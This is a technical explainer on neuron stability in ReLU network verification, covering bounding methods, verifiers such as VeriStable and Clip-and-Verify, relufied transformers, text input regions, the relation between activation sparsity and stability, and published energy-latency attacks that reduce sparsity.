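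Tjeng and colleagues therefore apply the methods from fastest to slowest and stop once one determines the sign. In the first layer they use only intervals, which are exact there because each pixel varies independently. In later layers they solve linear programs only for neurons that the intervals leave undecided. Using linear programs from the start more than doubled the time spent on bounds, from 3.4 to 7.7 seconds per image, without reducing the number of search nodes. A verifier can also skip the slower methods for any neuron that takes both signs on sampled inputs, since no bound can prove it stable.

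The error from quickly computed bounds grows with depth. In the digit classifiers of Xiao and colleagues, plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable ReLUs in the third layer by 128.5%. An improved version, which takes more memory and time, was off by less than 37% in that layer and by less than 0.4% in the first two. Two published counts for the same network and region can differ by a factor of two just because they used different bounding methods.

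### Splits that settle other neurons

Branching can stabilize neurons that are unstable on the full region. In the example above, h₁ and h₂ are both unstable on [−1, 1]. If the verifier splits on the first neuron, the second is also active in the active case, where x ≥ 0, and also inactive in the inactive case, where x ≤ 0. The verifier therefore needs only two cases instead of four.

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeriStable, a verifier built around this effect. VeriStable keeps a partial activation pattern, the list of phases fixed so far on a branch, and searches for neurons that are stable on the part of the region where that pattern holds.

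They illustrate the method on a network with two inputs and four hidden neurons. Fast initial bounds on one neuron run from −0.16 to 0.9. Linear programming raises the lower bound to 0, so the neuron is stably active before any branching, and only the other three might need splitting. VeriStable then splits on one of these. The bounds immediately prove the claim for the half where that neuron is inactive, but the half where it is active needs further splits. This split doesn't make any other neuron stable, because the network is too small.

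On Duong and colleagues' benchmarks, VeriStable solved 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT, the verifier it extends. This gain is the combined effect of finding stable neurons, searching in parallel, and using a rule for restarting the search. They report that each change also helped by itself.

Finding newly stable neurons requires computing new bounds, which is slow. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, recomputing all the bounds takes about 10 seconds per subproblem, according to Zhou and colleagues, and a search can have millions of subproblems. Most implementations therefore compute the bounds on hidden neurons once and keep them for the whole search, even though each split makes the region smaller.

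Clip-and-Verify, their 2025 method, updates the old bounds instead. The verifier already has linear functions of the input that bound each pre-activation from above and below. If a branch requires a pre-activation to be at least 0, its upper bounding function must also be at least 0, which is a linear constraint on the input.

Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1, and a split yields the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Another neuron has the pre-activation w = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, with bounds of −2.5 and 1.5. Relaxed clipping, the variant of the method that takes less computation, uses the constraint to shrink the range of each input. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ must be at least 0, and by the same reasoning x₂ must also be at least 0. On the smaller box, w lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so the bounds still don't show that the neuron is stable.

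The other variant, complete clipping, keeps the constraint itself. The expression 1 − x₁ − x₂ is never positive on this branch, so for any β ≥ 0,

w ≥ w + β·(1 − x₁ − x₂).

The smallest value of the right-hand side over the original box is β − 0.5 − 2·|1 − β|. Setting β = 0 gives the old bound of −2.5, while β = 1 raises it to 0.5, so the neuron is stably active on this branch and needs no split. With one constraint, the method searches only for the best β, a single number regardless of how many inputs there are. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear programming solver that they stopped after ten iterations.

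The largest reported reduction in subproblems was 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million, on a benchmark of neural-network controllers where the verifier split input ranges rather than ReLU phases. On benchmarks with ReLU splits, adding the method to the β-CROWN verifier raised the number of proved claims from 119 to 126 for one set of image classifiers and from 135 to 140 for another. Tighter bounds don't always save time. On a third benchmark, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but took 2,846 seconds, compared with 1,581 for the original verifier.

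### Undecided neurons that need no binary variable

Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, show that a neuron can lose its binary variable without being stable. Suppose the verifier wants the smallest value of

f = 2h₁ − 3h₂ + 1,

where h₁ and h₂ are outputs of undecided neurons in the last hidden layer. The solver makes f small by pushing h₁ down. The constraints h₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ ≥ z₁ stop it at max(0, z₁), which is the correct output, so it needs no binary variable for h₁. It also makes f small by pushing h₂ up. There the correct output is the smallest value that the constraints allow, and without a binary variable the solver would move to the top of the triangle.

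So only undecided neurons with negative weights in the objective need binary variables in a minimisation, and only those with positive weights need them in a maximisation. In the earlier example, computing the exact upper bound on z = h₁ − h₂ − 0.2 requires a binary variable for h₁ but not for h₂.

Xu and colleagues describe the reduction in binary variables as 50% in the last hidden layer. This figure holds for the lower and upper bounds taken together, since each undecided neuron needs a binary variable in only one of the two problems. Proving f(x) ≥ 0 requires only the lower bound, where the reduction can range from none to all of the layer's binary variables, depending on the signs of the weights.

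Neurons in earlier layers don't get this benefit, because their outputs go into the constraints on later neurons and not into the objective. Xu and colleagues prove that a complete method needs the binary variables for these neurons, assuming P ≠ NP (the standard conjecture that the hardest problems of this type have no fast general algorithm). This is true of networks in general, but not of every network. If all the weights after the first hidden layer were non-negative, f would be a convex function of the input, and finding its minimum would require no binary variables.

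Their verifier, LayerABS, still makes some use of the idea in intermediate layers. To compute an exact bound for a neuron there, it takes the neuron's pre-activation as the objective and temporarily treats the preceding layer as the last. The resulting bounds are tight enough to prove that some neurons in later layers are stable.

Xu and colleagues tested their encoding alone, without LayerABS's other techniques, on ten small image classifiers with at most 200 neurons per layer. Average time fell by 10% to 34% on the problems that finished within 2,000 seconds, and by 2% to 24% when unfinished problems were included. On the largest network, the number of unfinished problems fell from 79 to 78 out of 100. Xu and colleagues write both the standard encoding and their own with a single constant M in place of the bounds l and u. Tjeng and colleagues found this form very slow, so the gain over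 an encoding with separate bounds could be different.

After this change, the number of binary variables no longer equals the number of undecided neurons. It can't be used to count unstable neurons either, because a neuron without a binary variable may still switch phase inside the region.

### What changes in a relufied transformer

Because a transformer's feed-forward networks process each token separately, the verifier needs a separate copy of every ReLU for each token position, with its own l and u. Llama 7B has 32 layers with 11,008 feed-forward neurons each, so after relufication it has

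32 × 11,008 = 352,256

The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified had 107,496 ReLUs in total. Stage 2 of Mirzadeh and colleagues' relufication applies ReLU to two more vectors of 4,096 entries per layer, which adds 262,144 ReLUs per position.

A neuron in a transformer can be stable at one position and unstable at another, so a claim that it is stable is incomplete without the positions. If a prompt has 100 tokens and only the 50th may vary, every ReLU at the first 49 positions is trivially stable, because each position in Llama depends only on itself and earlier ones. The other 51 positions contain about 18 million feed-forward ReLUs. In the large convolutional network in the table above, which was trained to make bounds tight, only 0.65% of the ReLUs were undecided. The same share here would leave about 117,000 undecided.

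Llama's feed-forward networks also have gates, and these take the model outside the mixed-integer encoding. Let g be the gate's pre-activation and v the matching entry of the up projection. The unit's output is

h = ReLU(g)·v.

If the gate is stably inactive, the unit can be removed from the problem. If the gate is stably active, h = g·v, which is not linear because both factors depend on the input. Fixing the gate's binary variable therefore does not make the unit linear. For example, let g = x + 2 and v = x for x in [−1, 1]. The gate's pre-activation ranges from 1 to 3, so the gate is stably active, but the output is x² + 2x.

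A verifier can enclose a product between linear functions, much as it encloses a ReLU in a triangle. The standard enclosure uses only the ranges of the two factors. In this example, it allows h to be anywhere from −1 to 1 at x = 0, although the true value is 0. To narrow the enclosure, the verifier has to split the range of g or of v, because the gate's phase is already known and splitting on it doesn't help. Each split narrows the enclosure but doesn't make the product linear.

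Stably active and stably inactive neurons are equally useful in an ordinary ReLU network, but in a gated network a stably inactive gate is much more useful. It removes both a ReLU and a product, while a stably active gate removes only the ReLU. The double ReLU in *Turbo Sparse*, ReLU(g)·ReLU(v), gives each unit a second way to be stably zero, but it also doubles the number of phases to determine.

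Models without gates, such as OPT, avoid these products in the feed-forward network but not elsewhere. Attention multiplies input-dependent quantities together and passes the results through softmax, which contains exponentials. The normalisation layers divide by a quantity that changes with the input. The encoding of Tjeng and colleagues requires every layer to be piecewise linear, but relufication makes only some of a transformer's layers piecewise linear.

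Branch and bound can still handle such functions if it splits at points other than zero. Zhou and colleagues tested Clip-and-Verify on an image-classifying transformer with softmax layers. Clip-and-Verify raised the share of claims proved from 59% to 61% and cut the average time per proof from 22 to 11 seconds. That transformer has about 76,000 parameters, and Llama 7B has roughly 90,000 times as many.

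### What an input region can be for text

Text has no direct equivalent of the box of pixel values around an image, because a token can't change by a small amount. The model first turns each token into a vector called its embedding, and the verifier can define a region over either tokens or embeddings.

The region can be defined by a list of permitted substitutions, such as a few synonyms for certain words, which makes it a finite set of token sequences. This meets Tjeng and colleagues' requirement that a region be a union of polyhedra (shapes with flat sides), because a single point counts as a polyhedron. If the set is small, running the model on every sequence shows whether the claim holds and which neurons are stable, up to rounding error, without bounds or binary variables. Ten choices at each of five positions give 100,000 sequences, which is few enough to run. Raising the number of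 positions to 20 gives 10²⁰, which is far too many.

For sets of that size, the verifier can give each permitted token its own binary variable at each position and require exactly one token to be chosen there. The embedding at each position is then a linear function of that position's variables. This encoding represents the region exactly, but the search must branch on tokens as well as on ReLUs.

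The other option is to replace the permitted embeddings with a continuous region that contains them. This region could be the smallest box around them, their convex hull (all weighted averages of the points), or all vectors within ε of the original embedding. If the claim holds on the larger region, it holds for every permitted text. But the claim can fail on the larger region and still hold for every permitted text, because the counterexample may lie between embeddings, at a point that doesn't correspond to any text.

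The shape of the region also affects how many neurons count as stable. Suppose two synonyms have the embeddings (0, 1) and (1, 0), and a neuron computes x₁ + x₂ − 1.5. Its pre-activation is −0.5 for both words and everywhere on the line between them, so the neuron is stably inactive on their convex hull. But the smallest axis-aligned box around the two points also contains (1, 1), where the pre-activation is 0.5, so the neuron is unstable on the box. If a neuron's pre-activation is a linear function of the embedding plus a constant, the neuron is stable on the hull whenever it is stable across the words, because such a function takes its extreme values at the hull's corners, which are words. This may not hold for neurons after the first nonlinear layer.

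An ε-ball around a token's embedding may contain no other token's embedding if ε is small, in which case a proof covers only the original text. If ε is large enough to reach the nearest synonym, the ball also contains many vectors that correspond to no word, and a neuron has to keep its phase on those too to count as stable.

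## Why many zeros per input do not make neurons stable

A layer can output at least 95% zeros at every input in a region and still have no stable neuron there. This happens when each input activates only a few neurons, but different inputs activate different ones. Two input dimensions are enough to build an example.

### A sparse layer with no stable neurons

Place n vectors of length 1, called w₁ to wₙ, at equal angles round a circle, and let neuron i compute

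zᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x − cos 9°,

where cos 9° is about 0.988. The input region is the unit disc, which contains every point at distance 1 or less from the centre.

If x is on the edge of the disc, wᵢ·x is the cosine of the angle between x and wᵢ, so the neuron is active when that angle is less than 9°. The weight vectors of the active neurons lie in an 18° arc, or 5% of the circle, so with n = 1,000 each input on the edge activates 49 or 50 neurons. Inputs further in activate fewer, and those within 0.988 of the centre activate none. This inner part makes up 97.6% of the disc's area, so for data spread uniformly over the disc the activation sparsity is 99.92%.

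Each neuron has a pre-activation of −0.988 at the centre and 1 − 0.988 = 0.012 at the point x = wᵢ. Both points are in the disc, so all 1,000 neurons are unstable. If the angle were 0.9° instead of 9°, with enough neurons to fill the circle evenly, every input would give at least 99.5% zeros and every neuron would still be unstable. The angle can be made smaller still, so no sparsity level below 100% guarantees even one stable neuron.

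The zeros can still help a verifier once it starts branching. With n = 20, the regions in which the neurons are active don't overlap, so at most one neuron is active at a time. Only 21 activation patterns can occur, compared with about a million (2²⁰) for 20 independent neurons. When the verifier splits on a neuron, all the others are inactive in the branch where that neuron is active, and tight enough bounds will prove it. But the verifier needs proof that the active regions don't overlap, and a sparsity figure measured on data doesn't provide it.

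### The same weights with other biases

If the bias is an arbitrary b instead of −cos 9°, then zᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x + b. Over the disc, wᵢ·x ranges from −1 to 1, so the neurons are stable exactly when b ≥ 1 or b ≤ −1.

| Bias b | Range of z on the disc | Zeros on uniform data | Stable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −3 to −1 | 100% | all, inactive |
| −0.988 | −1.988 to 0.012 | 99.92% | none |
| 0 | −1 to 1 | 50% | none |
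| 0.988 | −0.012 to 1.988 | 0.08% | none |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 0% | all, active |

The last row shows that the converse also fails. With b = 2, every neuron is stably active, like B in the first example, and the layer outputs no zeros.

### What sparsity does bound

Sparsity does put some limits on stability. Let I be the share of neurons that are stably inactive on the region, A the share that are stably active, and U the share that are unstable, so that I + A + U = 1. A stably inactive neuron is off at every input in the region, and a stably active one is on. (This leaves aside pre-activations of exactly zero, which s(x) counts as off.) For any input x in the region, therefore,

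I ≤ s(x)

A ≤ 1 − s(x).

At 95% sparsity, at most 95% of the neurons can be stably inactive and at most 5% stably active. These limits add up to 100%, so the share of unstable neurons could still be anywhere from none to all. If 950 of 1,000 neurons are always off and 50 are always on, the sparsity is 95% and every neuron is stable. The circle network has the same sparsity on the edge of the disc, but none of its neurons are stable.

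The inequalities are more informative when used to infer sparsity from stability. In Tjeng and colleagues' adversarially trained convolutional network, 18% of the ReLUs are stably inactive and 70% are stably active, so sparsity within the verified regions must average between 18% and 30%. In the certified network, 65% are stably inactive and 32% are stably active, so sparsity must average between 65% and 68%. The certified network is sparser and has fewer undecided neurons, but the adversarially trained network is also mostly stable, despite having few zeros.

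A second input gives a limit on U. If s(x) is larger than s(x′), then I can be at most s(x′) and A at most 1 − s(x), so

U ≥ s(x) − s(x′).

The difference in sparsity between any two inputs in the region is a lower bound on the share of neurons that are unstable. Comparing the two activation patterns neuron by neuron gives a tighter bound, because every neuron that is on at one input and off at the other is unstable.

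Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, of which x activates 100 and x′ activates 160. The sparsities are 90% and 84%, so at least 6% of the neurons, or 60, are unstable. If 70 neurons are active at both inputs, then 30 are active only at x and 90 only at x′. The activation patterns therefore differ in 120 neurons, so at least 12% are unstable. The difference in sparsity reflects only 60 of these because the 30 neurons that switch off between x and x′ offset 30 of the 90 that switch on. In the circle network, two opposite points on the edge both have 95% sparsity, but their patterns differ in 10% of the neurons.

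U is at least the share of neurons that have been both active and inactive across the inputs tested, so testing more inputs can only raise this lower bound. But high sparsity makes the test slow. If each input activates at most 50 of 1,000 neurons, it takes at least 20 inputs to activate every neuron once.

Trained language models use different neurons for different inputs. Using aggregated sparsity, Mirzadeh and colleagues found that about half the neurons in OPT-6.7B, the model with 97% zeros, had been active at least once after 150 tokens. At most 3% can have been active on every token, so at least 47% were active on some tokens and inactive on others within an average prompt. These neurons are unstable over any region of FFN inputs that contains all 150 vectors. A region around a single token's vector is much smaller, and fewer neurons may change phase there.

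### When sparsity over a whole region forces stability

The circle network needs at least two input dimensions. On an interval, a first-layer neuron's pre-activation is an affine function of x, so a neuron that is active anywhere on the interval is active at one or both endpoints. If at most k neurons are active at each endpoint, at most 2k are active anywhere on the interval, and the rest are stably inactive. For example, if 95% of first-layer neurons output zero at each endpoint, at least 90% are stably inactive.

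Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks*, use the same argument for any polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. If it has V corners and at most k first-layer neurons are active at each, then at most k·V neurons in that layer are active anywhere in it. For a box, V doubles with each added input dimension. A four-dimensional box has 16 corners, so with 95% sparsity at each corner, at most 16 × 5% = 80% of the neurons are active anywhere in the box, and at least 20% are stably inactive. In five dimensions the product is 160%, so the bound no longer guarantees any stably inactive neurons. A box around a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners.

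The convex hull of a few word embeddings is a better case, because it has at most one corner per word. If ten words are permitted and each leaves 95% of the neurons that take the embedding directly as input inactive, at most half of those neurons can be active anywhere on the hull, and the rest are stably inactive.

Biases also affect how many different neurons can be active across a region. Li and colleagues prove that if a one-layer ReLU network has no biases and at most k of its neurons are active at every point of a ball around the origin, then at most 2k of its neurons ever output a non-zero value. The proof compares x with −x, where x is a point in the ball at which no neuron with non-zero weights has a pre-activation of zero. Without biases, negating the input negates each pre-activation, so each neuron with non-zero weights is active at exactly one of the two points. At most k neurons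 are active at each point, so there are at most 2k neurons with non-zero weights.

The gates in a relufied Llama have no biases either, so the 62% sparsity that Mirzadeh and colleagues measured in Llama 7B depends on the vectors that text produces. Reversing the sign of every vector entering those gates would reduce the sparsity to 38%. Text may never produce the reversed vectors, but if a region contains both a vector and its opposite, every gate with non-zero weights is unstable over that region.

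With biases, the same construction works for the ball as for the disc. Li and colleagues choose directions at least 60° apart and make each neuron active only within 30° of its own direction, so the active regions are separate caps on the surface of the ball. They prove that q such directions fit in 16·ln(2q) dimensions, rounded up, which is 233 dimensions for a million neurons. At most one neuron is active at any point in the ball, so sparsity is at least 99.9999%. Yet every neuron is unstable, because it is on at the tip of its own cap and off at the centre of the ball.

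Li and colleagues built this network to answer a question about learning. They wanted to know whether a wide network that activates few neurons per input has the capacity of a small network. They measure capacity by Rademacher complexity, which is how closely the best network in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1 on m inputs. For a network with s neurons, of which at most k are active at every point of a fixed domain, they prove an upper bound of

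C·W·R·min{k, √(sk/m)·ln(2m)^1.5} + k·B/√m,

where C is a constant, W and B limit the sizes of the weights and biases, and R limits the length of the inputs. The logarithm aside, the first term grows with √(sk). For s = 10,000 and k = 100 that is 1,000, compared with 100 for a network that has only 100 neurons and 10,000 for one in which all 10,000 may be active together.

The bound depends on the total width s because different inputs can use different neurons. Li and colleagues show that on suitable domains the dependence is unavoidable, with lower bounds that match up to logarithms. On the whole ball without biases it disappears, since only 2k neurons can do anything. It returns when B is at least 0.87·W·R and the input has enough dimensions for the caps. (They don't claim that 0.87 is the exact threshold.)

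All these results require the sparsity limit to hold at every point of a domain fixed in advance. Li and colleagues note that sparsity observed on a training set can't substitute for this requirement. Even when the limit holds, it yields stable neurons only in the special cases above.

### Inputs optimised to reduce sparsity

Trained networks usually have no such limit, and an attacker can search for inputs that activate more neurons than usual. The aim is to slow down a device whose hardware saves work by skipping zeros, or to drain its battery.

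Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan (2020), in *Sparsity Turns Adversarial*, did this with gradient descent on the input image. The number of non-zero activations changes only in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient. They therefore replaced each activation's contribution to the count with tanh(β·activation), which is 0 when the activation is 0 and close to 1 for most positive values when β is large. A second term in the objective penalised changes in the predicted label, so that the outputs would not reveal the attack. They tested four image classifiers, from a small network for digits to VGG16, a 16-layer network for photographs.

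| Permitted change to the image | Sparsity divided by | Time on a simulated accelerator multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance at most 0.8 or 0.9 | 1.16 to 1.52, average 1.25 | 1.12 to 1.43, average 1.19 |
| Any valid image | 1.55 to 1.82, average 1.70 | 1.37 to 1.59, average 1.48 |

The classifiers started with roughly 50% to 70% zeros. Dividing by 1.25 lowers 50% to 40% and 70% to 56%, a drop of 10 to 14 percentage points. By the inequality above, at least roughly that share of neurons would be unstable on a ball of radius 0.8 or 0.9 around a typical test image. The estimate is approximate because Krithivasan and colleagues counted zeros among the values entering each layer, after any pooling, while a verifier would count the ReLUs themselves.

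Ordinary test data did little to reveal this. One classifier's sparsity varied by only about 6% across 500 ordinary images. Even the least sparse clean image in each test set had 1.58 to 1.78 times the sparsity of the least sparse attacked image. The attack raised many pre-activations from just below zero to just above it. Neurons with small margins can switch on this way while their outputs stay too small to change the label.

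*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) includes a similar attack in a wider study of inputs that waste energy. Its best-known result is a rise of about 30 times in the energy and time that some language models used, but this came mainly from text that breaks into many tokens or triggers long outputs. Fewer zeros had a much smaller effect. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, 59.6% of ReLU outputs were non-zero on natural images and 68.5% on optimised ones, and energy use on a simulated chip rose by only 3%.

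Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, repeated the experiment on the same seven classifiers and looked for the cause. They noticed that the optimised images were mostly flat areas of one colour. The filters in a convolutional network respond to patterns, so on a flat image their outputs cluster near zero. Batch normalisation then rescales and shifts these outputs, by amounts fixed during training, before they reach the ReLU. In the networks they examined, this mapped zero to a positive value more often than to a negative one. When the outputs cluster tightly around zero, a small shift can make nearly all of them positive, and the ReLU then sets very few to zero.

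An attacker can therefore skip the optimisation and generate almost uniform images. For ResNet-18, this took practically no time, compared with about 25 minutes per image for the earlier methods, and worked slightly better:

| Images given to ResNet-18 | Non-zero ReLU outputs |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 49.5% |
| Natural photographs | 59.2% |
| Optimised by gradient descent | 67.2% |
| The 100 least sparse photographs | 68.0% |
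| Almost uniform | 71.0% |

These figures are averages, so at least one noise image activates 49.5% of the ReLUs or fewer, and at least one almost uniform image activates 71.0% or more. If the figures weight every ReLU equally, at least 21.5% of the ReLUs in ResNet-18 are unstable on the region of all valid images. In the other six networks, the gap between noise and the 100 least sparse photographs ranged from 2.7 to 13.5 points. The result does not apply to a small region around one photograph, because such a region contains neither noise images nor almost uniform ones.

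The true minimum sparsity may be lower than these attacks found. Müller and Quiring point out that the filters in a layer look for different patterns, so no image is likely to activate them all, and that an attacker has less control over the deeper layers. But this doesn't prove a limit. In the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "worst case" for a maximum that someone has proved or established exhaustively, since most studies only find inputs that require a lot of computation. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) applies the attack to spiking neural networks, which communicate in pulses.

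These attacks show that average sparsity doesn't hold for every input, but they don't measure stability. A successful attack gives a lower bound on the number of unstable neurons, which may be loose. If an attack fails, that proves nothing about stability, even if sparsity can't go any lower. In the circle network with 1,000 neurons, every neuron is unstable, but no input in the disc activates more than 50 of them, so an attacker can't push sparsity below 95%.

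Proving a minimum sparsity is itself a verification problem. The easiest method is to compute bounds on each neuron's input and count the neurons they prove stably inactive. For the circle network this count is zero, so the method guarantees only 0% sparsity. To prove the true minimum of 95%, a verifier has to analyze the neurons jointly and show that no input activates more than 50 of them.

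## How far a neuron's phase holds around an input

The circle network has no stable neurons partly because its input region is so large. Verification usually concerns a small region around one input, where sparsity is more likely to help. If most neurons are off at the centre by a wide margin, most of them will still be off at the edge. But we can't infer the margins from sparsity alone, because a ReLU neuron outputs zero whether its pre-activation is −3 or −0.001.

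### An exact rule for the first layer

A first-layer neuron computes z(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + b. Let the region contain every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε. Moving coordinate j by the full ε changes z by ε·|wⱼ|, and the direction of each move is free, so all the changes can push z the same way. Over the region, z therefore takes every value from z(x) − r to z(x) + r, where

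r = ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

The neuron is stable exactly when |z(x)| ≥ r.

Neuron A from the first example, ReLU(x − 0.9), illustrates the rule. The interval [0, 1] has centre 0.5 and ε = 0.5, and A's only weight is 1, so r = 0.5. A's margin at the centre is 0.4, which is less than r, so A is unstable. On [0, 0.5], the centre is 0.25 and r = 0.25. The margin at this centre is 0.65, which is greater than r, so A is stable.

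*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) gives the corresponding formula for other distance measures. For a ball of Euclidean radius ε, r is ε times the Euclidean length of the weight vector. The rule is exact only if the region is the whole box or ball. Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, so a box around an image often has parts cut off, and a neuron that fails the rule may still be stable on what remains.

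Sparsity depends on the sign of z(x), and stability depends on its size relative to r. Either one helps predict the other only if sign and size are related in the distribution of pre-activations.

### A layer with normally distributed pre-activations

Suppose that the pre-activations of a layer's neurons at x follow a standard normal distribution, and that all the neurons have the same r. Subtract a threshold t from each of them before applying the ReLU, as the shifted ReLU does. If Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a, then

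share of zeros at x = Φ(t)

share of unstable neurons = Φ(t + r) − Φ(t − r).

A plain ReLU has t = 0 and gives 50% zeros. Setting t = 1.645 gives 95%.

| r | Unstable, plain ReLU (50% zeros) | Unstable, threshold 1.645 (95% zeros) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.0% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 11% |
| 1 | 68% | 26% |
| 2 | 95% | 64% |

The sparser layer has fewer unstable neurons in every row. For small r it has about a quarter as many, because the normal curve is about a quarter as high at 1.645 as at 0. For r = 2, however, 64% of its neurons are unstable even though 95% are off at x. Only 36% are stably inactive, another 59% are off at x but turn on somewhere in the region, and nearly all of the 5% that are on at x can turn off. Raising the threshold until only 5% of neurons are unstable would require t = 3.645, and then only about one neuron in 7,500 would be on at x.

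Moving the threshold away from the bulk of the pre-activations makes neurons stable, whether or not it produces more zeros. The effect is equally strong in either direction. With t = −1.645, the layer has only 5% zeros, and its unstable shares are exactly those in the right-hand column.

Whether r is closer to 0.1 or to 2 depends on the region and the number of inputs. For independent, normally distributed weights with mean zero and no biases, the average r, in units of the standard deviation of the pre-activations, is about

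0.8 · ε · d / (Euclidean length of x).

A 784-pixel image with values between 0 and 1 has a Euclidean length of at most 28, so ε = 0.1 gives at least 2.2. If x has 4,096 entries of typical size 1 (the vectors inside Llama 7B have 4,096 entries), ε = 0.01 gives about 0.5. Trained weights can leave far fewer neurons undecided than random ones. In the adversarially trained convolutional network that Tjeng and colleagues verified at ε = 0.1, only 11% of the ReLUs were undecided. This may be partly because each convolutional neuron takes input from a small patch of the image, which keeps d small.

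Even 2.1% of the feed-forward ReLUs in a relufied Llama 7B is more than 7,000 ReLUs at a single token position.

### A small disc in the circle network

In the circle network, every weight vector has length 1, so every neuron has r = 0.1 on a disc of radius 0.1. If the disc is centered at a point p on the edge of the original region, part of the disc lies outside that region. A neuron whose weight vector makes an angle θ with p has pre-activation cos θ − 0.988 at p, and it is unstable on the disc if this value is within 0.1 of zero. That holds for angles up to 27.4° on either side of p, so about 15% of the neurons are unstable, although only 5% are active at p itself.

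| Radius of the disc around p | Stably inactive | Stably active | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 93% | 2% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

So 85% of the network's neurons are stable on this smaller disc, although none are stable on the unit disc. At the centre of the unit disc, where every pre-activation is −0.988, all the neurons keep their phase out to a radius of 0.988.

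With the same weights and a bias of 0, half the neurons are active at p, and only 6.4% are unstable on the disc of radius 0.1. Raising sparsity from 50% to 95% therefore more than doubles the unstable share, whereas it reduced the share in the normal example. Weight vectors that point nearly the same way as p all have a cosine close to 1, so the density of pre-activations is high near 1, where the higher threshold lies. For a small radius r, the unstable share is about 2r times the density of pre-activations at the threshold, so raising the threshold can increase or decrease the share, depending on the density at the new threshold.

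The normal example is probably the better guide to wide layers, because the dot products of an input with many randomly oriented weight vectors are close to normally distributed in high dimensions. The shifted ReLU that Mirzadeh and colleagues tried on Llama moves the threshold from 0 to 1. If the distribution of pre-activations has a single peak at or below zero, its density is lower at 1 than at 0, so the shift should make the gates more stable in small regions around their input vectors.

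### Why the rule weakens in deeper layers

The pre-activation z of a deeper neuron is not a linear function of the network's input, so we can't bound its change by adding up a fixed set of weights. A common substitute is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that z never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. If |z(x)| ≥ L·ε, z can't cross zero within distance ε of x, so the neuron is stable there. A neuron can also be stable when |z(x)| is less than L·ε.

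The available values of L are usually too large. The standard method bounds how much each layer can magnify a change and multiplies the bounds, as if every layer's worst case occurred at once. For the earlier neuron with z = h₁ − h₂ − 0.2, h₁ and h₂ are both ReLU(x), so each changes by at most as much as x does. The absolute values of the weights 1 and −1 add up to 2, so L = 2. On [−1, 1], where ε = 1, the condition therefore requires a margin of 2. The actual margin is only 0.2, but the neuron is stable because z is −0.2 for every x.

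Even with the smallest valid L, the condition can fail for a neuron that never changes phase, because L also counts movement away from zero. A neuron with z = −0.1 − ReLU(x) has L = 1 and a margin of 0.1 at x = 0, so the condition fails for any ε above 0.1, even though z never rises above −0.1. The first-layer rule is exact because a linear function moves equally far in both directions over a box or a ball.

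### How inactive neurons reduce sensitivity

Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, use sparsity to get a smaller L. For each inactive neuron, they divide the margin by the Euclidean length of its weight vector to get the distance the layer's input must move before the neuron can turn on. They then pick the s inactive neurons with the largest distances. The smallest of these s distances is a radius within which all s neurons are guaranteed to stay off.

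Inside that radius, deleting the s neurons doesn't change the network's output. The deletion removes s rows from the layer's weight matrix and the matching columns from the next layer's. Removing rows or columns never increases a matrix's operator norm (the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector) and often reduces it. In the circle network with 1,000 neurons, the full weight matrix can lengthen a change in the input by a factor of up to 22.4. On the disc of radius 0.1 around p, about 848 neurons stay off, and the remaining rows can lengthen a change by a factor of at most 11.9.

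Choosing a larger s reduces the norm but also the radius, because the chosen set then includes neurons closer to turning on. Muthukumar and Sulam therefore treat s as adjustable. If one inactive neuron has a margin of 0.001, requiring it to stay off would shrink the radius to almost nothing, so it is better to leave it out of the set. Neurons outside the set may switch, so the reduced network is still nonlinear.

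For a neuron in a deeper layer, the tolerated distance is measured at that layer's input. Dividing it by the product of the reduced norms of all earlier layers converts it to a distance in the network's input. For example, if a third-layer neuron can tolerate a change of 0.6 in its layer's input and the first two layers have full norms of 3 each, the guarantee covers network input changes of up to 0.6/9, or about 0.067. If holding inactive neurons off reduces both norms to 2, the limit rises to 0.6/4 = 0.15. Zeros with good margins in early layers therefore extend the guarantee for later ones. This is a benefit of sparsity, although the result is still only a sufficient condition.

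The same bound gives a certificate for the predicted label. Let A be the matrix that turns the last hidden layer into class scores, and L the product of the reduced norms. A change of length δ in the input moves the scores by at most ‖A‖·L·δ, and the gap between the top two scores can shrink by at most twice that. The label is therefore safe as long as δ is within the radius and also at most

(gap between the top two scores) / (2·‖A‖·L).

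Trying every combination of s across the layers would take exponential time. Muthukumar and Sulam instead guess a value of δ and go through the layers in order, keeping inactive every neuron whose distance exceeds the change that could have reached its layer. They then check the label and adjust δ by binary search. They prove that for ReLU networks this choice is the best their certificate allows.

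The sparsity-based method was tested on images of handwritten digits and house numbers, using networks with two hidden layers of 500 neurons. For networks with ordinary training, RecurJac, an established method, certified more images. For networks trained with a penalty that pushes the weight vectors in each layer towards right angles, the sparsity-based method did best on the digits and was among the best on the house numbers. It was also considerably faster.

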